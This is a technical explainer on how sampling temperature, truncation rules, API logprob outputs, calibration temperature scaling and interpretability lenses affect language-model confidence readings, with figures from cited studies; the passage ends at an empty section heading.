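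Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, designed a truncation rule to keep the same tokens at any temperature. It sorts the logits, divides each drop between neighbors by its rank and by the range from the highest logit to the lowest, and keeps the tokens above the largest resulting value. Temperature rescales the drops and the range equally, so the cutoff stays in place. This argument doesn't cover the rule's fallback for very flat distributions, which sets a minimum number of tokens to keep, equal to 3 divided by the range, rounded down. That minimum would rise at high temperatures if it were computed from tempered logits, so it is unaffected only because the algorithm uses the raw ones.

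Temperature changes the tokens' probabilities even when the set of tokens stays the same. In mathematics tests by Ding and colleagues, top-k sampling with k = 20 kept the same 20 tokens at every temperature, but its accuracy fell almost to zero at T = 10, where the draw is close to an even choice among the 20.

### What accuracy across temperatures can show

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) measured how these settings affect answers. The study ran thirteen open-weight models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 on 50 questions each from GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and MMLU-Pro (ten-option multiple-choice questions). Ten of the models also ran under eight decoding configurations: greedy decoding (always taking the top token), plain temperature sampling, four truncation rules applied after temperature, and top-p and min-p applied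 before it. Each sampled configuration ran three times per question.

La Rosa chose the temperatures to bracket the defaults that people use, and checked several of those defaults in July 2026. The default was 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 for the inference program llama.cpp, and 1.0 for the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces. Mistral suggested 0.15 in its model cards. For a token with a raw probability of 60% in the three-token example, a readout that used the tempered probabilities would show 73%, 65%, 60% and 99% at these four settings, respectively.

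Without truncation, six of the thirteen models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. In those six models, the share of responses that reached the length limit or gave no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of finished but wrong answers did not rise. Post-training affected the size of the loss, since Hermes-3-8B lost 19 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 although they share a base model.

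Truncation helped mainly where temperature had already done damage. On the six robust models that ran all the configurations, no rule gained more than 3.3 points at 0.7 or 1.0, although with so few questions a true gain of up to 9 points remains possible. The MMLU-Pro accuracies of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four levels of numerical precision, show the opposite case:

| Decoding rule | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
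|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 47.8% | 39.7% | 7.0% |
| Top-p, temperature first | 51.3% | 46.0% | 16.0% |
| Top-p, truncation first | 50.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Min-p, temperature first | 51.2% | 50.8% | 39.5% |
| Min-p, truncation first | 51.2% | 50.2% | 43.5% |
| Top-nσ | 51.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% |

At T = 1.3 under top-p, the order of operations changed accuracy by more than 20 points. At 0.7 and 1.0, it changed accuracy by at most 4 points on Llama and on the other models that were tested with the full set of rules and that La Rosa did not preselect for fragility. An operator using ordinary settings might therefore never notice from the answers which order the software uses, even though the probabilities differ.

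The study measured accuracy but not confidence, so the effect on confidence has to be inferred. Qwen3-4B scored 64.0% on MMLU-Pro at T = 0.7 and 64.7% at T = 1.3. For any fixed text, the higher temperature makes the model's token probabilities less concentrated. Its apparent certainty therefore changed while its accuracy barely did, so confidence scores based on these temperature-adjusted probabilities can't be equally well calibrated at both settings.

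Good accuracy under a decoding rule also doesn't validate the probabilities that the rule produces. Greedy decoding is the limit of temperature sampling as T approaches zero, where the chosen token has a probability of 100% at every step. Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.0% on MMLU-Pro with greedy decoding, the best result of any configuration, even though these probabilities would indicate certainty about every answer. The large gains from truncation at T = 1.3 show that tokens sampled from the tail were disrupting the text, but not that the renormalized probabilities match how often the model is right.

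### Temperature fitted for calibration

Temperature scaling uses the same formula as decoding temperature, but to calibrate the model's probabilities rather than to adjust the text it generates. An analyst takes questions with known answers and finds the T at which the model's probabilities best fit those answers. Guo and colleagues popularized the method for neural networks in 2017, and Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

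The usual way to fit T for calibration is to minimize the average surprise, −log p_T, of the correct answers. Suppose a model gives 90% to one of two options on every question and is right 75% of the time. The best fit is T = 2, which makes the probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1. Those are in a ratio of 3 to 1, giving 75% and 25%. A decoding temperature of 0.7 would instead raise the 90% to 96%, further from the model's actual accuracy. Overconfident models need a T above 1 for calibration, but common decoding settings are at or below 1.

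Mattei and Loureiro show that this fit has a single solution as long as the model gets at least one calibration question wrong and its predictions are not all ties. At the solution, the model's average entropy equals the average surprisal of the correct answers. If the model gets every calibration question right, which can happen by luck when the calibration set is small, the best T is zero and the model appears certain of everything. One safeguard is to forbid any T below 1.

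Recent work on language models mostly concerns the overconfidence that appears when developers tune a pre-trained model to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions. The expected calibration error was 14.9% after training on example answers, 25.1% after further training on preferences, and 25.2% after adding reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

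On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, they fitted a separate T for each subject, which reduced the average error of Gemma-3-12B from 23.7% to 9.7% and that of Llama-3-70B from 12.9% to 8.4%. They also fitted T without labels, by matching the tuned model's probabilities to those of a pre-trained model, which tend to be better calibrated. This fit uses only questions on which the two models choose the same answer, because on the others the pre-trained model may give the tuned model's choice less probability than an even split among the options would, and the best match is then an infinitely high temperature. Fitting without labels reduced the error to 8.6% for Gemma and 7.8% for Llama, slightly better than fitting with the small set of labels.

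Labels still help in other comparisons. *BaseCal* (2026), another method that uses signals from the pre-trained model, beat the other label-free methods in 29 of 30 settings. It roughly matched labeled temperature scaling on two of its five datasets and did worse on the other three.

A fitted temperature may not carry over to new kinds of questions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four preference-tuned models on multiple-choice exams. They fitted T either on a general instruction dataset or on questions from the same exam collection, and measured these calibration errors:

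| Model | No scaling | T fitted on general data | T fitted on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8% | 25.1% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5% | 27.4% | 5.6% |

The last column comes from a different sample of test questions, so small differences between columns mean little. But the temperature from general data left two of the four models less well calibrated than no scaling did. The two-option example shows how this can happen. If the model's 90% answers in a new subject are right 90% of the time, T = 2 still lowers their probability to 75%, which is 15 points too low.

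Jin and colleagues, like Luo and colleagues, computed these multiple-choice confidences over the answer options alone. There is no reason to expect a temperature fitted to four letters to suit the full vocabulary, where raising T above 1 shifts much of the probability to the tail. At position A, a T of only 1.3 lowers the top token's probability from 50% to 7.6%.

Calibration can also improve without helping an overseer separate right answers from wrong ones. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied temperature scaling to the confidence that a model trained by reinforcement learning stated in its answers to medical questions. The fitted temperature was about 47.9, which compressed stated confidences of 0.5 to 1.0 into a range of about 0.50 to 0.62, so a rule that accepted answers above 0.8 would no longer accept any. The ranking of the answers stayed the same, so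 discarding the least confident ones improved accuracy no more than it did before scaling.

The ranking can improve when temperature changes which answers the model samples. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers per question from three instruction-tuned models, grouped the answers by meaning, and measured confidence over the groups. A single fitted temperature generally gave better results than fixed temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, and better results than methods that adjust each token separately. They scored how well the entropy of the groups separated correct from incorrect answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the score for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.57 at T = 1.0, 0.67 at T = 0.5 and 0.78 at the fitted temperature,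 with each group's confidence equal to its share of the ten answers.

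## What do interfaces return, and how much probability is missing?

How much truncation and temperature distort a readout depends on which probabilities the interface returns. It may return them for every token, for a short list of tokens, or for none. When a model picks a letter on a multiple-choice test, a short list leaves out almost no probability. In open-ended text, it typically leaves out a few percent on average, but much more at some positions.

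### What each interface returns

| Interface | What a user can get |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (Chat Completions) | Up to 20 top logprobs per position, on models that support them |
| Google (Gemini) | Logprobs, in Google's own format |
| Anthropic (Claude) | None |
| vLLM | As many logprobs as the operator allows, raw by default or processed |
| Hugging Face Transformers | The whole vocabulary, as raw "logits" or processed "scores" |
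| llama.cpp (server) | A list of the length the user requests, raw by default or processed |

The OpenAI row is current as of December 2026, and the last two rows describe options that both programs already had in 2025. The entries for Google and Anthropic come from Docs.rs' *logprobe*, the documentation of a tool that checks logprob data for errors. That page also lists Perplexity, Groq and OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 models as having no logprobs. It is undated, but the list can't be older than August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. Lists like this need checking, because *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, by the tool's author (Sneiderman, 2026), names Groq among the providers that the tool supports.

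OpenAI warns that support for request settings differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. On its reference page, the example reply from GPT-6.2 Astra has an empty logprobs field, but the example request doesn't ask for logprobs, so the empty field doesn't show that the model can't return them.

Outsiders therefore can't compute token-level readouts for some of the best-known closed models. Most of the measurements below come from open models that researchers ran themselves.

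### Raw and processed values

vLLM has a setting that returns one of four kinds of values: raw logprobs, processed logprobs, raw logits or processed logits. Processed values reflect every adjustment, including temperature, top-k and top-p.

Transformers offers the same choice under two names that are easy to confuse. Its "logits" are the model's raw outputs, and its "scores" are those values after temperature, truncation and other adjustments. Softmax turns the logits into p, but it turns the scores from a top-k run at temperature 1 into the renormalized distribution q, because truncation has set the discarded tokens' scores to negative infinity.

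An analyst can also mistake logits for logprobs. In a GPT-2 file shown as an example in the Docs.rs documentation, the token "quick" has a supposed logprob of 4.28, which would mean a probability of about 7,200%. A logprob cannot exceed zero, so any positive value reveals the mistake, but it can go unnoticed when all the logits are negative.

Software may also apply a token mask, which bars certain tokens from the output, for instance to guarantee valid computer code. A mask changes the probabilities in the same way as truncation, except that a formatting rule decides which tokens stay. If the rule allows only an opening bracket, that bracket's processed probability is 100%, even if the model gave it 2%.

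A milder adjustment is logit bias, a number that the user adds to a token's logit before sampling. OpenAI says that a bias of −100 should ban a token, a bias of 100 should force it, and values between −1 and 1 should make it less or more likely. Adding 1 multiplies the token's odds by about 2.7, which raises its probability from 20% to about 40%, for example. If the interface computes logprobs after adding the bias, the user sees the 40%.

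In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) made two programs, vLLM and SGLang, reproduce fixed texts one token at a time. They write that the programs compute the returned logprobs after the step that forces each token, so they captured the values before that step. The vLLM guide describes the opposite default, so testing a particular setup is safer than assuming it follows the documentation.

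A user can run such a test by sending the same prompt several times with different settings and comparing the logprobs at the first position of the reply. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the gap between the top two logprobs if the values are processed and leaves it unchanged if they are raw. With a strict top-p setting, the processed probabilities of the few remaining tokens should add up to one. A bias of −100 on the top token should remove it from a processed list but leave it first in a raw one.

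Repeated requests can return slightly different numbers even when no setting has changed, because the results can depend on which other requests the hardware handles at the same time. This can also change which tokens make the list. Price and colleagues queried five Qwen models up to 64 times at each of 1,500 positions and combined the top-20 lists. The combined lists had 3% to 5% more tokens than a single list, or about 10% more for a model that routes each token through different parts of its network.

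A larger discrepancy can appear when a user submits finished text for scoring, because the software may score text with different code than it uses to generate it. SGLang's scoring function gave zero probability to at least one token in 37% of the texts that SGLang had just sampled. For vLLM, the figure was 0.6%. When Price and colleagues replayed the texts through the normal generation code, both figures fell to zero.

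### How much probability a short list leaves out

Shapiro and colleagues, who built a hallucination detector from top-20 logprobs, measured how much probability the most likely tokens hold in 12 language models. The ranges below run from the lowest model to the highest:

| Tokens kept | Retained mass | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57–65% | 35–43% |
| 5 | 88–98% | 2–12% |
| 10 | 93–99% | 1–7% |
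| 15 | 94–99% | 1–6% |
| 20 | 95–99.7% | 0.3–5% |

Most of the gain from returning more tokens comes from the first few. Going from one token to five adds about 30 percentage points of retained probability mass, but going from 10 to 20 raises the lower end of the range by only two points.

Shapiro and colleagues conclude that entropy computed from 20 tokens closely approximates the entropy of the full vocabulary. That is reasonable when the 20 tokens hold nearly all the probability, but doubtful when they miss several percent. Suppose the 20 tokens have a renormalized entropy of 1 bit and the tail is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens. With 0.3% of the probability missing, the full entropy is 1.06 bits. With 5% missing, it is 1.73 bits, so the truncated figure leaves out more than 40% of the uncertainty.

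Missing mass also varies with the task. The Docs.rs documentation gives these results for individual replies from GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models:

| Task | Tokens listed | Temperature | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5 | 0 | about 0% |
| Factual answer | 5 | 0 | 0.10% |
| Creative writing | 20 | 0.7 | 1.15% |

The creative reply had the most missing probability mass, even though its list was four times as long. These are demonstrations, not a controlled experiment, because both list length and temperature differ between tasks.

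The same documentation reports that a top-five list for GPT-2 leaves out 30% of the probability, but this is based on only nine tokens. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the 12 models that Shapiro and colleagues measured lose 2% to 12% with a top-five list. Still, other models and longer lists can also leave out a large share, as in Srivastava's figure of 22.6% outside the top 50.

The logprobe tool also reports an "entropy bias", which is 0.37 bits for the GPT-2 sample. This is the difference between two entropies computed from the same five tokens, one with renormalization and one without. The name could mislead because neither is the full entropy, so their difference doesn't measure how much entropy truncation removed.

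In another example from the documentation, five possible greetings have probabilities of 60.7%, 13.5%, 3.0%, 1.7% and 0.8%, which leaves 20.3% missing. Their renormalized entropy is 1.10 bits. But no unlisted token can be more likely than the last one on the list, so the missing 20.3% must be spread over at least 25 tokens. The full entropy is therefore above 2.5 bits, more than twice the renormalized figure.

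### Why a small average can hide a large gap

In ordinary text, many tokens are nearly certain given the text before them. For example, once a model has written the first fragment of "Colosseum", there is little doubt about the rest. Several continuations are plausible at other positions, such as the start of a sentence, a name or a number, and the tail can hold substantial probability there. An average over all positions combines a few of these uncertain positions with many near-certain ones.

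If 95 positions in a text are each missing 0.1% of their probability and five are each missing 40%, the average is 2.1%, which describes none of the 100 positions. An overseer looking for where the model was unsure would get the least reliable entropies at the five positions that matter most.

The average missing mass does limit how many positions can be missing much of their probability. GPT-4o-mini's creative reply had 150 tokens and an average missing mass of 1.15%, so the missing probabilities add up to about 1.7, and at most three positions could be missing more than half. With an average of 5%, the top of the range Shapiro and colleagues found, up to one position in ten could be missing half.

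The GPT-2 sample shows this unevenness, with two of its nine positions missing more than half their probability. Sneiderman ran a larger test on 140 open-ended completions, with 1,000 logprobs at each position. At k = 20, about one position in five was missing more than 1% of its probability. This count is more informative than an average, but it doesn't distinguish positions missing 2% from those missing 50%.

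Sneiderman notes at the start of the post that 20 tokens are only about 0.01% of a vocabulary of more than 200,000. But those 20 tokens can easily hold 99% of the probability.

Perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a model, depends only on the logprob of each token in the text. Truncation therefore doesn't distort it as long as the interface returns those logprobs, although the post also warns that missing mass does. In the setup used by Shapiro and colleagues, vLLM always returns the logprob of each token in the text, even when the token ranks too low for the list.

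OpenAI's interface returns a logprob of −9999 for a token outside the top 20. When a model samples at temperature 1 without truncation, the chance of drawing such a token equals the missing probability. If 5% of the probability were missing, this would happen about once every 20 tokens. A single −9999 in a 150-token text lowers the average logprob by about 67, which makes the perplexity meaningless.

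### Multiple-choice calibration barely changes

To measure how truncation affects calibration, Sneiderman ran four models with vLLM and collected up to about 99,000 logprobs per position, close to the full vocabulary. Sneiderman then cut these lists to 13 lengths, from one token to the full list, and computed the expected calibration error at each. For multiple-choice questions, the error was the same with five tokens as with 99,000.

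Sneiderman tested whether the calibration error changed by less than 2 percentage points, and all four models passed. A test of this kind only rules out effects larger than its margin, so the post is wrong to describe the result as proof that the effect is zero. The evidence is also preliminary, because in April 2026 Sneiderman had released the data but described the accompanying paper as still in preparation.

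We have good reason to expect the result anyway. On a multiple-choice test, the confidence readout is usually the probability of a single letter. The raw probability doesn't depend on the length of the list, as long as the letter is on it. Renormalizing over the listed tokens multiplies the probability by 1/(1 − ε), where ε is the missing probability. But ε is tiny, because the prompt asks for one of a few letters and a model that follows instructions puts nearly all its probability on them. In Sneiderman's tests, open-ended text had about 100 times as much missing mass as multiple-choice answers at every list length.

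In open-ended text, many words could reasonably come next, so more of the probability lies in the tail. The usual confidence measures also depend on the tail, because they average entropy over hundreds of positions instead of using the probability of one known token.

A model can be poorly calibrated even when the interface returns a complete list of probabilities. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 91% confidence but answered 39% of the questions correctly. Across the 11 models that Sneiderman tested on easier questions, calibration error ranged from 6.6% to 56.4%. For answers longer than one token, switching between five common formulas for combining the token probabilities, such as taking the average or the lowest, changed a model's calibration error by 15 to 29 percentage points.

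### Normalizing over the answer labels

For short answers, the choice of denominator can matter far more than the length of the list of returned probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compares the raw probability of a model's answer letter, as the first token of the reply, to the same probability divided by the total for all valid letters. Papers often use the same name for both.

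Karmakar and Chatterjee ran five small instruction-tuned models on five datasets with five versions of each prompt, which gave 125 combinations of 500 questions each. Changing the denominator moved the calibration error by 14.9 percentage points on average, and by more than 20 points in 24% of the combinations.

Part of that effect came from their scoring. They had used one rule to identify the letter the model chose and another to decide whether the answer was right, and the two could disagree. With a single rule for both, the average change was 11.4 points. The median was only 1.7, so most combinations barely changed, but 18.4% of them still changed by more than 20 points.

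The prompt makes much of the difference. These figures use the original pair of scoring rules:

| Prompt | Average change in calibration error | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 13.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Instruction before the question | 8.5 points | 5.6 points |
| Three worked examples first | 24.7 points | 20.4 points |
| Different answer format (step-by-step reasoning on two of the five datasets) | 17.3 points | 10.0 points |
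| No explicit instruction | 10.7 points | 4.7 points |

A model that reasons step by step is likely to begin with a word such as "The" or "Let", so every answer letter has a low raw probability as the first token. But the largest change under the original rules occurred without such reasoning, when the prompt asked Mistral-7B for a different answer format on SST-2, a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative. The model's calibration error fell from 89.1% with raw probabilities to 6.6% after normalizing over the labels. Normalizing can only raise a letter's probability, so the raw confidence must have been far too low.

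For the same reason, normalizing increases the error if the raw probability is already too high. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend the normalized version for comparing papers, and ask researchers to state which version they used.

They also checked whether truncation could explain the results, since they had collected only the top 200 logprobs. The top 200 included every valid label for 98.0% of the questions on SST-2 and 78.6% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. But the missing letters had little probability. The top 200 captured more than 96% of the probability on valid letters for every dataset, so truncation was a minor factor in this study.

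That finding applies to lists of 200 tokens and may not hold for the 20 that OpenAI's interface allows. An unlisted token can have at most 0.5% of the probability when 200 tokens are listed, but almost 5% when only 20 are. Even a very small missing probability matters if the listed labels are also improbable. Suppose "A" has 0.30% and is on the list, while "B" has 0.25% and just misses it. Normalizing over the listed labels gives "A" a confidence of 100%, while normalizing over both labels gives the correct figure of 55%.

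### Open-ended entropy keeps rising with longer lists

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) gives an indication of how much entropy even a list of 100 tokens misses in longer text, because it reports experiments run with k = 100 and then repeated with k = 5,000. The experiments compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions tuned to follow instructions. The models came from three families, and each wrote 100 texts for each of 100 prompts in four kinds of task.

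One of their measures divides the total entropy of a text by the average length and converts the result into an effective number of equally likely options per token. A value of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were tossing a coin at each step. Some of the values changed greatly with the longer list:

| Model and task | k = 100 | k = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base, stories | 7.40 | 20.1 |
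| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned, stories | 2.93 | 8.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, base, sentence completion | 4.77 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned, sentence completion | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Gemma-3-12B, tuned, mathematics | 1.16 | 1.16 |

For Llama's base model on stories, the increase is equivalent to 1.4 bits per token. This doesn't only reflect what the shorter list left out, because k also limited which tokens the models could sample. For Qwen's base model on sentence completion, the published figures imply that the average text grew from about 530 tokens to 715, so the second run evidently produced different text. A rare token can lead a model into an unfamiliar context where its later predictions are less certain, so part of the rise may come from the new text rather than the longer list.

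Truncation also affected comparisons between base and tuned models. The tuned models often had much less probability in the tail, so a short list hid much less of their uncertainty. Tuning appeared to reduce Qwen's effective options for sentence completion by 65% at k = 100, but the reduction was 89% at k = 5,000.

The study's main results had the same direction at both list lengths. Tuning reduced the effective number of options in all 12 comparisons at both k = 100 and k = 5,000. But one of the more surprising results was weaker with the longer list. At k = 100, tuning appeared to increase the total entropy of stories in two of the three families, by 1.9% in Qwen and 29% in Gemma. At k = 5,000, tuning reduced total entropy by 25% in Qwen and increased it by only 4.4% in Gemma, with a standard error of 6.8 points.

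The choice of k also changed the measured relationship between length and uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues correlated the length of each text with its entropy per token. For stories by Llama's base model, the correlation was −0.24 at k = 100, which suggests that longer stories were more predictable, but 0.20 at k = 5,000, which suggests the opposite. The effect of tuning was more consistent. It raised the correlation in the same 11 of 12 comparisons at both values of k.

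### Comparing two programs that run the same model

Truncation can also affect checks on whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. Price and colleagues compared two programs, vLLM and SGLang, running the small open model Qwen3-0.6B with identical weights. They generated 512 texts of 500 tokens with each program, then estimated the total variation distance between the two programs' distributions over whole texts. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no texts in common.

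Total variation distance equaled the missing mass in the earlier comparison of p with q, but here it measures disagreement between two programs that both truncate. Part of this disagreement arises at the cutoff. If both programs keep the top 20 tokens, a token ranked 20th in one and 21st in the other can be produced only by the first. Even if such a mismatch had only a 0.1% chance of occurring at each position, about 39% of 500-token texts would contain at least one.

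| Tokens kept | Total distance | From tokens that only one program kept | From differences in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

Longer lists nearly eliminated the mismatches at the cutoff, but differences in probability remained. The total distance was still falling at k = 100, so Price and colleagues declined to estimate its value without truncation. They recommend reporting such distances with the list length, text length and serving setup.

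The distance also depended on what the programs wrote. At k = 20, it was 0.59 for a story and 0.37 for computer code. Tokens had an average probability of 70% in the code and 54% in the story. More predictable tokens tend to lie further from the cutoff, and the two programs also gave them more similar probabilities.

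## Why is a lens's confidence on a different scale from the model's own?

A lens readout from an inner layer resembles the model's own next-token distribution, but its probabilities are on a different scale, even before any truncation. Some lenses estimate something other than the next token, and all of them apply a normalization step that changes how sharp the result looks. So a 40% reading from a lens doesn't mean that the model gives the token a 40% chance of coming next.

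### What the three lenses estimate

To predict a token, a model normalizes the activation from its last layer and takes its inner product with each row of the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per token. These inner products are the logits. The three main lenses apply the same steps to the activation h from an earlier layer, but differ in what they do to h first.

| Lens | Formula | What it estimates |
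|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | softmax(W_U norm(h)) | The prediction if the remaining layers added nothing |
| Tuned lens | softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b)) | The model's final next-token distribution |
| Jacobian lens | softmax(W_U norm(Jh)) | Words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later |

Each layer of a model adds its output to the activation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the logit lens by setting the later layers' outputs to zero. This assumes that a concept at an inner layer already points in the direction it will have at the output, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes.

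The tuned lens does not rely on that assumption. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues trained a matrix A and a constant vector b to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. This objective penalizes wrong probabilities as well as wrong rankings. If an early activation carries little information about the next token, the lens gets the lowest loss by spreading probability over many tokens. The other two lenses are not trained to match the model's probabilities.

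The Jacobian lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here shows how much a small change in each entry of h changes each entry of the final activation. J is the average of these tables over a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens. The averaging is meant to pick out words that an activation makes the model likely to produce in general, rather than in one context.

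This design makes the lens's probabilities differ from next-token probabilities in three ways. First, J averages effects on the current position and all later ones. A model may write "orange" now and "lemon" two sentences later, but softmax makes the two words share the same 100%. Second, J describes the effect of small changes, but the lens applies it to the whole activation, without a constant term like the tuned lens's b. Third, the averaging comes before normalization. *REVEAL* (2026) points out that the effect of normalization depends on the context, so averaging the changes in the final activation is not the same as averaging the changes in the logits.

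Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses with the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens matched it best at every layer. The Jacobian lens matched it worst through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens. They call this "a feature rather than a defect", because the lens is meant to reveal intermediate steps. On one question whose answer was "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model, which was closer to the final answer but hid the reasoning that led to it.

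### Normalization as a hidden temperature

Many current models use root-mean-square (RMS) normalization. It divides an activation by r, the RMS size of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, write the Jacobian lens's logit for a token w as

logit(w) = ⟨d(w), h⟩ / r(Jh),

where the angle brackets mean an inner product and d(w) is the direction at that layer that favors w. The divisor is the same for every token, so it can't change their ranks. But it divides every gap between logits, just as a decoding temperature does, so a larger divisor gives a flatter distribution.

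Dividing by r also discards the activation's original length. If every entry of h doubles, r doubles too and the logits stay the same. Before the learned constants are applied, every normalized activation has a length equal to the square root of its number of entries. Only its direction can vary, so the sharpness of the distribution depends on how much better the activation aligns with some token vectors than with others.

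A modest difference in how closely an activation aligns with a token's vector can greatly change the token's probability. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries, so its normalized length is 64, and every token vector has a length of 1. Ignoring the learned constants, a token's logit is 64 times the cosine of the angle between its vector and the activation. If the top token has a cosine of 0.25 and the other 49,999 tokens have a cosine of 0, the top token's logit is 16 and its probability is 99.4%. If its cosine is 0.125 instead, it still ranks first, but its logit is 8 and its probability is 5.6%.

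A lens probability therefore can't show how strongly an activation affects the output. Two activations that point the same way get identical readouts, even if one would shift the final layer ten times as much as the other. Unrelated content in an activation, such as the part of speech of the current word, can also flatten a readout. If some of this content remains after multiplication by J but doesn't favor any token, it raises r and lowers the top probability, even when the model is fully confident in the word.

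Unlike a decoding temperature, which an operator chooses and can apply everywhere, the divisor r changes with every position and layer and can't be determined from the lens distribution alone. Belrose and colleagues describe one source of this variation, a few entries with very high variance that are unevenly distributed across layers. Large values in those entries raise the divisor for every token.

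The match with temperature is exact only for RMS normalization. GPT-2 uses an older method, LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean before dividing and adds a learned bias afterward. This bias gives each token a fixed score that the divisor doesn't affect. When the activation gives only weak evidence about the next token, these fixed scores can determine how the tokens rank.

### Entropy neurons

Some models regulate their final confidence through the same divisor. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied entropy neurons, units in the last layer that change the entropy of the output but barely affect the ranking of tokens. Their output weights are unusually large, yet they have little direct effect on the logits. They work in four steps:

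1. The neuron adds a vector to the activation in a direction that W_U almost ignores, so the inner products with the token vectors hardly change.
2. The added vector makes the activation longer.
3. Normalization divides by this larger size, which shrinks the gaps between logits.
4. Softmax produces a flatter distribution with the same top token.

About a dozen directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activations have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions.

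In the example about the capital of Australia, the logits were 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and Canberra had a probability of 63.6%. Suppose an entropy neuron in the last layer adds a vector at right angles to the activation and √3 times as long. The total length doubles, the logits halve, and Canberra falls to 42.9%, as it would at a temperature of 2. If the last layer did nothing else, a logit lens applied just before it would still show 63.6%. *INTRYGUE* (2026) also compares entropy neurons to a higher softmax temperature.

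To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced individual neurons' activity with its average and measured the change in the model's prediction error, then repeated the test with the divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor greatly reduced the effect of replacing the activity of six entropy neurons, in some cases to a small fraction of its original size, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that some internal features aligned with the directions that W_U ignores also shifted the output entropy, and that the shifts shrank when the experimenters intervened on the RMS normalization route. Other features in the same directions had a negligible effect.

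In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced LayerNorm's variable divisor with a constant throughout GPT-2 and fine-tuned the model to adapt. GPT-2 medium's average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and its expected calibration error rose from about 2% to 3.4%. Replacing the activity of any of the three main entropy neurons with its average increased the original model's prediction error, but doing the same in the altered model had no effect. Baroni and colleagues suspect that changes other than the loss of these neurons' effect also contributed to the added overconfidence.

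A lens applied before the last layer misses whatever the entropy neurons do there. A tuned lens can learn their average effect, but it can correct for how that effect differs between positions only if the earlier activation predicts the differences. The default Jacobian lens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 omits the model's last block because including it sometimes made the readouts noisier. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this block may be heavily specialized for calibrating next-token predictions. If so, omitting it to get clearer readouts also leaves out a part of the model that sets its confidence.

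The adjustment that a lens misses also depends on the text. Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons raise the entropy when a model is continuing a repeated sequence, which limits the loss from confident mistakes. A lens applied before these neurons could therefore overstate the model's confidence more on repetitive text than elsewhere. They also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Missing their contribution can change the lens's ranking of tokens as well as the sharpness of its distribution.

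Entropy neurons don't account for every difference in confidence. Models trained to follow instructions tend to be more overconfident than their base models, but Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that the entropy neurons were largely the same in both. They concluded that these neurons could not explain the difference in confidence.

### Evidence on bias and calibration

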